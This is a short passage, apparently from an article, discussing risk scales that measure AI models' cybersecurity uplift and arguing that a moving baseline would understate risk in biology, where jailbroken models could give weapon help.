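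That may be acceptable for cybersecurity, since defenders can use the same models to find and repair the flaws. Both scales cover only cybersecurity so far, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to cooperate on similar ones for other catastrophic risks. A moving baseline would be harder to justify in biology. Once a single poorly guarded model gave useful help with a weapon, jailbreaks that got the same help from other models would drop to zero on such a scale, even though that help would be easier to obtain than before.
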